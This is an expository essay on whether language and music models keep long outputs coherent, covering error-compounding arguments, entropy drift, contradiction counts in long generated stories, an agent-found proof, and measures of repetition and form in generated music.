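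But the number of things to learn about a text can grow with its length. Imagine a text in which each sentence states whether a fact, drawn at random from an endless list of independent facts, is true or false. Some facts come up often and others very rarely. Two halves of the text share one bit for every fact that both mention, and if the frequencies of the facts follow a suitable power law, the shared information does too. Relaxed Hilberg growth is therefore possible even in a text that has no plot and whose sentences could appear in any order. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) discusses sources of this type, known as Santa Fe processes, and attributes most of their shared information to identifying which version of the source produced the text.

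De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, applies a similar idea to the measurements of Scheibner and colleagues. The Random Language Model is a large family of randomly generated grammars. De Giuli assumes that each document has its own grammar, in which every rule has a switch. He also assumes that using a rule reveals the position of its switch. As the context grows, new rules appear less often, so each further token reveals less about the grammar. Once the grammar is known, the sentences are independent of one another.

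This model fits most of the measured curves well over a wide range of context lengths. In the fits, the loss levels off at 0.7 to 0.8 bits per character for web text and 1.2 for poetry. For web text, the shared information would still grow without limit, roughly as $n^{0.2}$ to $n^{0.4}$, so the relaxed conjecture is compatible with the mean-field interpretation.

The fit does not prove the model right. De Giuli read the data off published graphs and adjusted some of the fits by hand. For Llama and Qwen, the measured loss kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the theoretical curve was nearly flat. Scheibner and colleagues also see a difficulty for the simplest mean-field account, which treats a text as a random draw from a bag of words. Because they found no plateau, they conclude that, on that account, fixing the topic and style would have to leave less than half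 a bit of uncertainty per character.

The growing share of nearly certain tokens suggests that models also use more specific information. Knowing that a page is about sailing makes "mast" and "harbour" more likely, but it rarely makes one word almost certain. An earlier mention of a ship's name or a phrase that the page repeats can do that. Such tokens fit the evidence on key tokens and repeated phrases, and they depend on particular earlier words. However, a model can predict them without following what happens to the ship.

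Shuffling the earlier paragraphs and measuring the loss on the unchanged final part could separate these explanations. The shuffling would preserve topic, style and most names but disrupt the order of events. If the loss barely rose, most of the benefit of distant context would have to come from information that does not depend on order.

Even that test could fail to detect a plot. If a detective novel of 100,000 tokens has eight equally likely suspects, the name of the murderer carries three bits of information, or 0.00003 bits per token. De Giuli estimates the noise in the published loss curves at about 0.02 bits per character, so the curve would look the same whether a model identified the murderer or guessed at random.

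## Long texts that a model writes from its own output

The loss curves come from real text. When a model writes its own novel and names the wrong murderer, the name stays in the context and everything after it has to fit. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known defender of the view that this must ruin long outputs. He explained the argument in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If $e$ is the same at every token and the errors are independent, then

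$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ tokens}) = (1-e)^n.$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 87%. According to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, the chance of a flawless text falls to half at about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1%, and at about 700 if it is 0.1%. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need an error rate of 0.0007% to have an even chance of being flawless. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that LeCun showed the formula behind these figures on a slide in September 2025 and said the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

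The error rate depends on the model, not on next-token prediction itself, and a perfect predictor of an error-free source makes no errors. Suppose a model matches the source except that it gives 1% of its probability to tokens the source would never use. Its excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, but it produces an error-free passage of 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun's argument combines this accumulation of small per-token errors with some strong assumptions about the effect of an error.

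### What the argument assumes

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". If errors cluster, a long text is more likely to be free of them than the formula predicts. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong, but errors come in runs of ten, as when a whole clause is mistaken. A run then starts at about one token in a thousand, and the chance of 200 tokens without an error is 82% instead of 13%.

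Dependence can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a model in which earlier errors stay in the context and raise the failure rate $q_t$ at later steps:

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the failure rate when every earlier step was correct, and $c$ is the strength of the effect. With $\bar q = 0.1\%$ and $c = 1\%$, the failure rate is 0.27% at step 100 and 0.72% at step 200. These values are invented, and the equation is qualitative; nobody has fitted it to data.

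The error rate also need not be the same at every token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, distinguish $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, from the other $n-k$:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

They expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as context accumulates, and $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$. If $k$ grows as the logarithm of the length, the chance of a correct text falls only as a power of the length, and if $k$ stops growing, that chance stops falling.

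This argument depends mostly on the assumption about $k$. Suppose all errors fall on 9% of tokens, the share that Arbuzov and colleagues take from the research on key tokens. With an average error rate of 1%, the rate on those tokens is 11%, and the chance of 1,000 tokens without an error is about 1 in 40,000, which is worse than the 1 in 23,000 for errors spread evenly. Concentrating the errors helps only if the share of key tokens falls as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer the slower growth of $k$ as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark.

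A stronger objection is that a model can recover from its errors, for example by correcting a wrong intermediate result a few lines later. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track, in which a text can return to the track after leaving it. If each token has a 1% chance of leaving the track and a 10% chance of getting back to it, the probability that the text is on track levels off at about 91% as the text grows. Miranda suggests testing whether the formula or the chain better fits systems that work with a proof checker, but gives no results.

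A formal version of the pessimistic argument has to rule out such recovery. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. This is true if closeness is measured by counting the positions at which an answer differs from a reference answer, because later tokens don't remove earlier mismatches. It isn't true if closeness means similarity in meaning, since a solution that first gives 7 and then corrects it to 8 ends with the right answer.

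In *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant considers such corrections enough to refute LeCun. Another replies that they don't address a deeper worry, which is that the longer a model writes, the less its context resembles anything in the training data, so it has fewer examples of how to continue. This participant expects grammar to stay stable, because the web is full of small slips followed by correct text, but expects scientific papers to be harder, because their authors remove the mistakes before anyone else reads them. The discussion dates from the time of GPT-4. Later models have been trained on written-out reasoning that includes false starts, which probably supplies some of the missing examples.

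LeCun's formula also assumes that any error ruins the whole text. A false step does invalidate a proof until someone repairs it, but the plot of a novel still works if a character's eyes change colour partway through. For stories, the number of errors per 10,000 words is therefore more informative than the chance of having none.

### Entropy drift

Entropy offers a way to measure whether a text goes off course without deciding which tokens are wrong. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, define the entropy rate of a model as its average uncertainty per token over text that it generates itself:

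$$R(q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bar q}\big[-\log \bar q(x)\big].$$

The log loss $L(q)$ is the average of the same quantity over real text. For a perfect model, both equal the entropy of the source. A model is calibrated in this sense if $R(q) = L(q)$. If $R(q)$ is higher, the model's predictions are more spread out on its own text than on real text.

A low log loss does little to guarantee calibration. Suppose the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$ nats per token and the vocabulary has $M$ tokens. Braverman and colleagues first mix a share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random sequences into the model, so that no sequence has a probability too close to zero. Pinsker's inequality then gives, for the mixed model,

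$$|L(q)-R(q)| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(n+1)}\,\Big(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}\Big).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, sequences of 1,000 tokens and an excess loss of 0.00002 nats, the bound allows a gap of 2.2 nats per token, even though that excess was small enough to keep every yes-or-no test of a passage within 0.1. For an excess of 0.01 nats, the bound is above 10.8 nats, the highest entropy a token can have, so it rules nothing out. Braverman and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in the worst case.

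The drift was also large in practice. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real web text and 61.2 on text it had generated, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. Two recurrent networks and another transformer also drifted, though the other transformer's perplexity rose only from 28.1 to 34.7. The entropy rose quickly as each text grew longer.

One correction raises the probability of every complete sequence to the same power, its only adjustable number, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Braverman and colleagues prove that the best choice of power calibrates the model without raising the log loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible sequence, so they also give a method that needs less computation and looks one token ahead. In their experiments, calibrating a recurrent network reduced the perplexity of its generated text by around 20 points.

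### Larger models drift too

GPT-2 is small by current standards, and larger models might not drift. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, using 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. These were base models, which are trained to predict the next token but not tuned to follow instructions. Each model was given 128-token passages of human writing and continued them for up to 1,024 tokens. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each.

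The log loss on the human texts stayed level or fell slightly as the texts went on, while the entropy on the generated texts rose almost throughout. For articles and stories, the entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but for code it rose more slowly in the larger models.

Cao and colleagues summarise this with a scaling exponent. The calibration error, which is the gap between entropy and log loss, is proportional to the model's size raised to this exponent. Across all the families, the exponent was around $-0.05$ for the two kinds of prose and around $-0.3$ for code, so a model 100 times as large would have 21% less calibration error on prose and 75% less on code. The newer families did somewhat better than the older ones.

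| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Prediction from rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

The last column comes from a deliberately simple theory. A model sees $m$ tokens in training, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. During generation the model behaves normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training. That token is then part of the context, the model has no experience of what follows it, and the rest of the text comes from a distribution with higher entropy. The probability of producing such a token at any one step is

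$$C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha-1},$$

where $C_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero. More data makes some rare tokens familiar, but it brings in new rare ones almost as quickly. For the programming solutions $\alpha$ is 1.5, which gives an exponent of $-1/3$.

In this theory, the average entropy can rise steadily without every text getting gradually worse. If one token in 10,000 derails the text, about a tenth of texts derail within 1,000 tokens and the rest are unaffected. The theory also assumes, as LeCun does, that a derailed text never returns to normal.

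The predictions roughly match the measurements, but the comparison covers only three datasets, and code differs from prose in many ways besides the frequency of rare tokens. Cao and colleagues ask for tests on more datasets. They also suspect that the newer model families improved because their developers used cleaner and less varied text at the end of training, though most of the companies have not published the details.

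High entropy does coincide with bad writing. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model continued Wikipedia articles, the good continuations had moderate entropy. Those with very high entropy were incoherent, and some broke down into fragments of web code. Those with very low entropy repeated themselves or copied training text word for word; one was an endless list of tropical storms.

### Stable output at the price of log loss

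Chatbots usually stay coherent for more than a page, partly because they rarely sample from the model's unmodified distribution. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A third method is to set the temperature below 1. All three methods reduce the chance that an improbable token will make the rest of the text incoherent.

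They also make the model a worse predictor. Suppose a model correctly gives one continuation a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its entropy and its log loss are both 0.47 bits. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities become 94% and 6%. The entropy falls to 0.33 bits, but the log loss on real text rises to 0.49 bits. A story that needs the unlikely continuation twice appears only a little over a third as often as it should.

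Cao and colleagues found this trade-off when they tried temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95. Each reduction in temperature lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. The temperature at which entropy and log loss matched was similar for small and large models, which would explain why developers use similar settings for both.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on instructions and good responses to them, had the same effect in the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families. In Qwen2.5 the effect was stronger for larger models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. In Llama 3, instruction tuning instead seemed to increase calibration error, and Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer's configuration. Some rise in log loss is also expected, because instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions rather than to predict how a stranger's story continues.

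A model with a lower log loss can write worse long texts. For example, a base model can have a lower log loss at a temperature of 1 than at 0.8 and still write less coherent pages at 1. The lower temperature improves the typical text but gives whole sequences the wrong probabilities, making unusual ones too rare.

The trade-off may not be unavoidable. Cao and colleagues describe a procedure that adjusts each token's probability according to the uncertainty of everything that would follow it:

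$$q'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto q(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\, e^{-\alpha_t F(x_{\le t})}.$$

$F$ is the expected total entropy of the rest of the text, and $\alpha_t$ is an adjustable number for each position (unrelated to the $\alpha$ above). A token that would make the rest of the text hard to predict has a high $F$ and loses much of its probability, while an unusual token with a predictable continuation loses less. They prove that this calibrates the model without raising its log loss, if another model can learn to predict $F$ accurately. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so nobody could run it at a realistic scale.

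### Contradictions in long stories

A text with stable entropy can still contradict itself. Researchers now look for subtler failures than the lack of a plot in *Sunspring*, such as a date in chapter eight that conflicts with one in chapter two.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts contained only a basic situation, while others supplied an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. A program built on OpenAI's o4-mini searched each story for contradictions in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and style. It picked out suspicious passages, compared them in pairs, and quoted both sides of every contradiction it reported. In one story, a label dates a gift of books to 1983, but twelve paragraphs later a character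 places the gift in her school years in the late 1970s.

| Model | Average length (words) | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

Most of these models have been replaced by newer ones, but GPT-5, which did best, already had fewer than one detected contradiction in every ten stories.

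The true rates are probably higher. To test the program, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The program found 55% of them, and 88% of the passages it flagged were real errors. Two professional writers of web novels found fewer than a fifth of the planted errors, so human readers would not have given a better count. If the program performs equally well on errors that arise naturally, GPT-5's rate is about one contradiction per 55,000 words. At a constant rate, a 75,000-word novel would contain between one and two on average, and about a quarter of such novels would contain none. LeCun's formula works fairly well here, but a novel with one or two contradictions is far from nonsense.

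The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, as it would if the error rate were constant. If errors caused further errors, the number would grow faster. The positions of the contradictions also show no sign of this effect. In six of the seven error types for which Li and colleagues report positions, the contradiction came on average between 34% and 49% of the way through the story. A constant rate would give an average of 50%, and a rising rate would give more. The evidence is indirect, however, because the program may miss more contradictions late in a long story.

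Many of the errors involve material from much earlier in the story. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of a story's length after the original fact, or about 2,800 words later in a 9,000-word story. Slips in narrative perspective, such as a change from "I" to "she", came after only 5%, so a model could make them without a failure of long-range memory.

Li and colleagues also measured entropy in two Qwen models. In passages with errors, entropy was 19% higher than in the text as a whole for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12% higher for the 30-billion-parameter model. They suggest using high entropy to flag passages for checking. But passages with names, dates and quantities may have higher entropy than average even when correct, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

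Counting errors per 10,000 words can mislead in other ways. GPT-4o wrote only about an eighth of the requested length, and a short story has less earlier material to contradict. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system that adds memory, checks and repairs to a story-writing model. It reports that some models had a lower density of errors in stories four times as long. It warns against concluding that longer stories are easier, since a small number of detected errors gives a lower density in a longer text.

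More importantly, a story without contradictions can still lack a plot. The chain of events from the letter to the lighthouse keeper's brother contradicts nothing. Li and colleagues' program checks for mysteries that a story introduces and then drops, but it doesn't measure whether the events build towards anything. It may also count a deliberate twist as an error. Because Li and colleagues ran it only on machine-written stories, their figures don't show whether human authors contradict themselves less often.

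### A proof found in 88 hours

Mathematics provides much better evidence that long outputs can stay coherent, because a single false step invalidates a proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof, and that it has passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

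Under LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate of about five in a trillion to have an even chance of writing 130 billion tokens without an error. The agents didn't need to be that accurate because they could abandon failed attempts and keep only what worked. The result refutes the claim that systems built on token-by-token generation can't produce long, exact arguments, but the formula could still hold for a model that writes one text from start to finish without going back.

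A checker can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to write a long proof. Suppose a model's next proof step is valid one time in ten. Without a checker, the chance of 1,000 valid steps in a row is $10^{-1000}$. If a checker rejects every invalid step and the model tries again, the model needs about 10,000 attempts in total. The system still needs some way to choose a promising direction, because the checker only tests whether each step is valid. According to OpenAI, the agents found the proof before the work in Lean began, so Lean may have helped more with repairing and certifying the details than with finding the main idea.

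The success is also weak evidence about next-token training alone, because models of this kind also go through reinforcement learning. In addition, thousands of agents could try different approaches and find each other's mistakes, and the final version had to pass a mechanical check. Nobody has reported what the same model would achieve without these additions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun accepts that systems that generate many candidates and keep the best can do something like reasoning in a simple way, but he calls the method "horribly inefficient". The use of 130 billion tokens for one proof is consistent with that criticism.

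Cao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing next-token training by itself, because it used base models with no truncation and no checker. The entropy rose within 1,024 tokens even in the largest models.

A program can look for conflicting dates in a story, but no program can certify that the ending follows from what came before, as Lean can certify a proof. Adding stages to the writing process doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues included two multi-stage systems, SuperWriter and DOME, which had 0.67 and 1.03 contradictions per 10,000 words. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer without the extra stages, although SuperWriter and DOME may have done worse because their underlying models were weaker.

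## Plausible notes and missing form in generated music

Much of musical form consists of repetition and return, which a program can detect by comparing notes. It can check whether a melody's opening comes back, for example, though it can't certify that the melody is good. This makes music a cleaner test of long-range structure than fiction, where someone has to judge what the events mean.

In *What is missing in deep music generation?* (2022), Dai, Yu and Dannenberg measured repetition in POP909, a collection of 909 Chinese pop songs. In 79% of the songs, new material takes up only 15 to 35% of the running time. More than half of the phrases repeat immediately. Notes are also harder to predict at the start of a phrase or section. A simple model trained on other songs had an average loss of 2.6 bits in the middle of a phrase, about 3.2 at the start of a phrase and over 3.5 at the start of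 a section. A model trained only on the rest of the same song, with repeats of phrases removed, had a loss about 1 bit per note lower.

A low average loss should therefore depend much more on predicting repetition than on following a plot. Knowing the murderer's name may lower the total loss on a whole novel by three bits, while recognizing a returning chorus makes nearly every note in it easier to predict. But continuing a chorus is a different ability from bringing it back. Under teacher forcing, the opening notes of each return come from the real song, but during generation the model has to produce them itself.

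This second ability lowers the loss only slightly. Suppose a song of 320 notes has five points where an old phrase is as likely to follow as a new one, and a model gives the old phrase a probability of 5% instead of 50%. Its excess loss averages 1.2 bits at each of these points, which is only 0.019 bits per note over the whole song. But in the songs the model generates, old phrases return at such points only a tenth as often as they should.

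### Measuring the form of an AABA tune

The standard tool for finding where earlier material returns is the self-similarity matrix, which AudioLabs' teaching notebook *Self-Similarity Matrix (SSM)* explains. A program describes each short stretch of the music by a few features, such as its pitches. It then compares every stretch with every other and writes the similarities into a square grid.

For a 32-bar tune in AABA form, with eight bars per section and exact repeats, the grid has 32 rows and 32 columns. Bar 1 matches bars 9 and 25, bar 2 matches bars 10 and 26, and so on, so each return appears as a diagonal stripe eight cells long.

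| | A (bars 1–8) | A (bars 9–16) | B (bars 17–24) | A (bars 25–32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bars 1–8) | main diagonal | stripe | | stripe |
| A (bars 9–16) | stripe | main diagonal | | stripe |
| B (bars 17–24) | | | main diagonal | |
| A (bars 25–32) | stripe | stripe | | main diagonal |

A tune that never repeated earlier material would produce only the main diagonal, where each bar matches itself. A long passage on one chord would appear as a solid block, because all its bars resemble each other.

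To turn the picture into a number, Jiang (2015) gives every segment of a piece a fitness, which expresses how much of the piece's repetition the segment explains and how well. If the repeats are exact, the segment has length $\ell$, all its occurrences together have length $m$, and the piece has length $N$, then

$$s=\frac{m-\ell}{m},\qquad c=\frac{m-\ell}{N},\qquad \text{fitness}=\frac{2sc}{s+c}.$$

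Subtracting $\ell$ excludes a segment's match with itself. Section A has $\ell=8$, $m=24$ and $N=32$, so $s$ is 2/3, $c$ is 1/2 and the fitness is 0.57. The first half of A also occurs three times but covers less of the tune, so its fitness is 0.36. Section B never returns, so its fitness is zero. Inexact repeats lower $s$.

Wu and Yang (2020), in *The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line*, built three structureness indicators on this measure. Each is the highest fitness of any segment within a range of durations: 3 to 8 seconds for short-term structure, 8 to 15 for medium-term and 15 or more for long-term. At 120 beats per minute, section A lasts 16 seconds and the tune's long-term score is 0.57. At 160 beats per minute, the section lasts 12 seconds, which is too short for the long-term indicator, so these scores depend on tempo as well as form.

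### From wandering melodies to Music Transformer

In 2016 Magenta, a Google research project on machine-made art and music, reported that basic systems could write a short melody that stayed in key but had trouble with verses and choruses. The output of recurrent networks often seemed "wandering and random".

Magenta's first remedy, Lookback RNN, changed what the network had to predict. If the next event in a melody was the same as the event two bars earlier, the correct answer in training became a label meaning "repeat the event from two bars ago" instead of the note itself. A second label did the same for one bar. When the third bar of a melody repeats the first, every correct answer in it is the same label, so the network doesn't have to store the notes. These labels built repetition into the vocabulary, but only for repeats one or two bars apart, and the last A in the AABA tune begins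 16 bars after the start of the previous one.

A companion model, Attention RNN, could access its recent outputs. Magenta's examples included a song in AABA form, but the form came from arranging two generated melodies in that order.

Music Transformer (2018) used attention that took account of how far back each earlier event was, which makes regular patterns easier to learn. Magenta gave three models the same motif from Chopin's "Black Key" étude. A recurrent network dropped the motif almost immediately. An ordinary transformer reused it, but the second half of its piece deteriorated, probably because the model had trained on samples only half as long. Music Transformer built several phrases from the motif. No labels marked what to repeat, so this reuse came from next-token prediction with a suitable architecture. However, Magenta selected these examples, and it also published failures with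 too much repetition or abrupt jumps.

A model that reuses motifs may still fail to repeat whole phrases. Dai and colleagues trained Music Transformer on POP909 and had it continue the openings of other songs. They listened to the results and analyzed them automatically, but found no repetition comparable to the repeated phrases in real songs. The generated songs used more distinct rhythms than real ones, and more rhythms that occurred only once. Even without repeated phrases, the melody became too predictable in the last 30% of each generated song, averaging less than 1 bit per note under a simple model, while real songs nearly always stay above 1 bit.

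### The Jazz Transformer

Wu and Yang trained their model on 409 improvised jazz solos, about 11 hours of music, and kept 22 others for testing. The model had about 41 million parameters. Three tokens represented each note's loudness, pitch and length, and other tokens represented the bar, the position within it, the tempo and the chords.

One version of the model also learned tokens for structure. These tokens marked the start of each phrase and shorter melodic idea, and the start and end of each section. A second A section, for example, began with tokens for "A" and for its number. Wu and Yang hoped this would lead the model to write similar chords and melodies for sections with the same letter.

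In a blind test, 59 people each heard two one-minute pieces by this version and two human solos, and rated them from 1 to 5. The model scored 2.69 for structure (recurring ideas, clear phrases and coherent sections), compared with 3.14 for the human solos, and 2.94 for overall quality, compared with 3.40. It also scored lower for memorability and richness, and all four differences were statistically significant.

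Wu and Yang then measured 50 generated 32-bar pieces at each of several stages of training. Besides the structureness indicators, they calculated chord irregularity, the number of different three-chord sequences as a percentage of all three-chord sequences in a piece. If every bar of A and B in the AABA tune had its own chord, the tune would have 18 different three-chord sequences out of a total of 30, or 60%.

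| Measure | Training loss 0.80 | Training loss 0.25 | Training loss 0.10 | Human solos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term structure | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Medium-term structure | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Long-term structure | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Chord irregularity | 79.2% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 40.4% |

At its best, the model reached three quarters of the human score for short-term structure, half for medium-term and about a third for long-term. Its loss fell by more than two thirds between the first two columns, but long-term structure barely changed. The structure tokens didn't improve it either. At a loss of 0.25, the version without them had a slightly higher long-term score, 0.14, although its short-term structure and chords were less like those of human solos.

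The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The human solos average about 100 seconds, while the model's 32 bars last 64 seconds at 120 beats per minute, and longer pieces have more time for repetition. Jazz soloists usually improvise over a fixed, repeating chord progression, whereas the model had to generate the chords as well as the melody. But Wu and Yang also compared the generated piece that listeners rated highest for structure with a human solo of the same length. Repetition in the generated piece disappeared at around 10 seconds, while in the human solo it extended to 20 or 30 seconds.

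### Recognising a continuation without producing form

The same model did well on a multiple-choice test in which it received the first eight bars of an unfamiliar solo and had to pick the true next eight from four options. At a training loss of 0.25, the version with structure tokens answered 83 of 100 questions correctly and the version without them answered 80, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

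The three wrong options came from other solos, so the model could reject them based on differences in tempo, key or style, without tracking form. The tempo tokens alone may have helped a lot, because they occur on every beat and the other solos would often have had a different tempo.

The scoring method also favoured this kind of evidence. Wu and Yang scored each option by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the option's tokens, but after the opening, the model predicted from its own output rather than from the option's earlier notes. Repeating or developing material within an option could therefore have little effect on its score. A harder test would take all four options from the same solo, so that they matched in tempo and style and the model had to identify which passage came next.

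The losses in the table are also training losses, so they don't show how well the model predicted new music. The model had more than 30 parameters for every token in its training data, so it could lower the loss by memorising solos. When the training loss fell from 0.25 to 0.10, accuracy on the multiple-choice test dropped, and Wu and Yang suspect overfitting. A model that predicted new solos well might have produced music with better form.

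Thickstun, Harchaoui and colleagues (2019) argue in *Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition* that, in theory, a low enough log loss guarantees good samples. The chain rule supports this, but their results show that the loss may reveal little about form. They trained models on about 2,300 scores, mostly classical and earlier music, and measured each model's history in steps. A step is any moment at which a note changes. Doubling the history from 10 to 20 steps lowered the loss by less than 1%, from 12.87 to 12.78 bits per beat.

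Twenty listeners then tried to tell the 10-step model's music from human compositions. With clips of 2 to 4 seconds they were right 5.3 times out of 10, hardly better than guessing. With clips of 10 to 20 seconds they were right 6.8 times. A model whose input covers only the last few seconds can return to an opening theme only by accident. Thickstun and colleagues don't claim that its music has long-term structure, and even the longest clips were too short to test for it.

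### Tokens that make repeats look alike

Some of the missing repetition seems to have come from the way older systems tokenized music. In REMI, a common scheme, tokens give each note's position within the bar, so a phrase that returns half a bar later gets different tokens. In *BEAT*, Qian, Gu and colleagues (2026) group notes by beat instead. For each pitch in a beat, one token describes its rhythm within that beat, so a beat of music gets the same tokens wherever it falls in the bar. They kept the ordinary next-token loss and used the same network for both schemes.

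One test used models trained on artificial pieces in which the first four bars repeat after a short delay. With a delay of two beats, 94% of the note onsets in the repeat were correct with BEAT tokens and 78% with REMI tokens. BEAT made copying easier to learn, but its tokens didn't indicate when to copy.

For real music, Qian and colleagues trained 150-million-parameter models on 208,000 piano pieces and had them continue four-bar openings. They measured the share of beats in each continuation that had not occurred earlier in it. After 120 beats, the share with BEAT differed from that in human pieces by 0.3 to 1.2%, while other schemes were off by 5 to 30%, some repeating too much and some too little. In a blind test with 32 listeners, BEAT's piano continuations scored higher than those of every other system. The human originals scored higher still. That difference was not statistically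 significant, but with only 32 listeners, this doesn't show that the two were equally good.

This is good evidence that plain next-token prediction can learn how much to repeat, but weaker evidence that it can learn form, because the measure ignores order. If no beat repeats within A or B, half the beats in the AABA tune are new. Shuffling all 128 beats would destroy the form but leave that share unchanged. The excerpts in the listening test also lasted only about a minute, which leaves little room for verses and choruses.

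### Missing form without next-token prediction

If next-token prediction were the main cause of missing form, a system that composes the whole piece at once should do better. Ou and Wang (2025) built such a system in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*. The system compresses each instrument's part in each bar into 64 numbers, then generates up to 128 bars together using diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it. They trained it on about 800 songs from POP909.

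Single generated bars were very realistic, and by a statistical measure of distance they were closer to a sample of real songs than another sample of real songs was. Ou and Wang measured form by adding up the lengths of all stripes of at least four bars on one side of the self-similarity matrix's main diagonal, then dividing by the length of the song. The AABA tune has three stripes of eight bars, so it scores 24/32, or 0.75. Real songs averaged 0.44 and generated ones about 0.16.

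So diffusion systems, like next-token predictors, can produce plausible bars with too little recurrence. *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation* (2026) shows a failure case from another diffusion system, in which the music becomes less organised towards the end. Ou and Wang's small training set may partly explain the low recurrence in their songs. When they doubled the compressed representation to 128 numbers, recurrence rose to 0.27, but 55% of the songs were then near copies of a particular training song. A model can therefore score higher for form by memorising songs that already have it.

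Songs generated from a preset layout of sections followed it in outline, but the system failed to write a coherent melody when the layout included a second verse. Each of these results rests on only 20 generated songs, and Ou and Wang ran no formal listening test.

### Writing a plan before the music

*MusicLayout* (2026) keeps next-token prediction but has the model write a plan before the audio. The plan is a series of tokens that give the start and end of each section, its type and its instruments. They also state which sections share material and how much each one varies it. The model then generates audio tokens with the plan in its context:

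$$p(\text{plan},\text{audio}\mid\text{prompt})=p(\text{plan}\mid\text{prompt})\,p(\text{audio}\mid\text{prompt},\text{plan}).$$

The chain rule allows this split without any change to the training objective, but with a plan, errors in form affect the loss much more. Training scores the plan separately, so a wrong decision about the chorus isn't averaged with thousands of audio tokens. This resembles Sharan and colleagues' proposal to score a model only at the steps that matter. However, the model doesn't learn on its own what a section is, because a purpose-built program extracted the training plans from symbolic scores.

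The fairest comparison is with a copy of the same model given the same further training without plans. One measure is how well section boundaries in the generated music match those in a reference piece, to within three seconds. On one test collection, the model scored 0.834 with plans it wrote itself, while the copy trained without plans scored 0.739. But the original model, ACE-Step 1.5, had scored 0.831 before this training. It had learned from real recordings, whereas the further training used synthesised audio, so the plans mostly made up for the damage done by the new training data.

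The boundary score is also a poor test of whether the model follows the right plan. It was 0.838 with a plan from the reference piece and 0.831 with a plan from an unrelated piece. And it doesn't measure whether earlier material returns, because a boundary only marks a change in the music.

The conditions differ more clearly in ratings by musically experienced listeners, who scored how similar each piece's structure was to the reference's on a scale from 0 to 5.

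| Version | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Plan taken from the reference | 2.56 |
| Original ACE-Step 1.5 | 2.32 |
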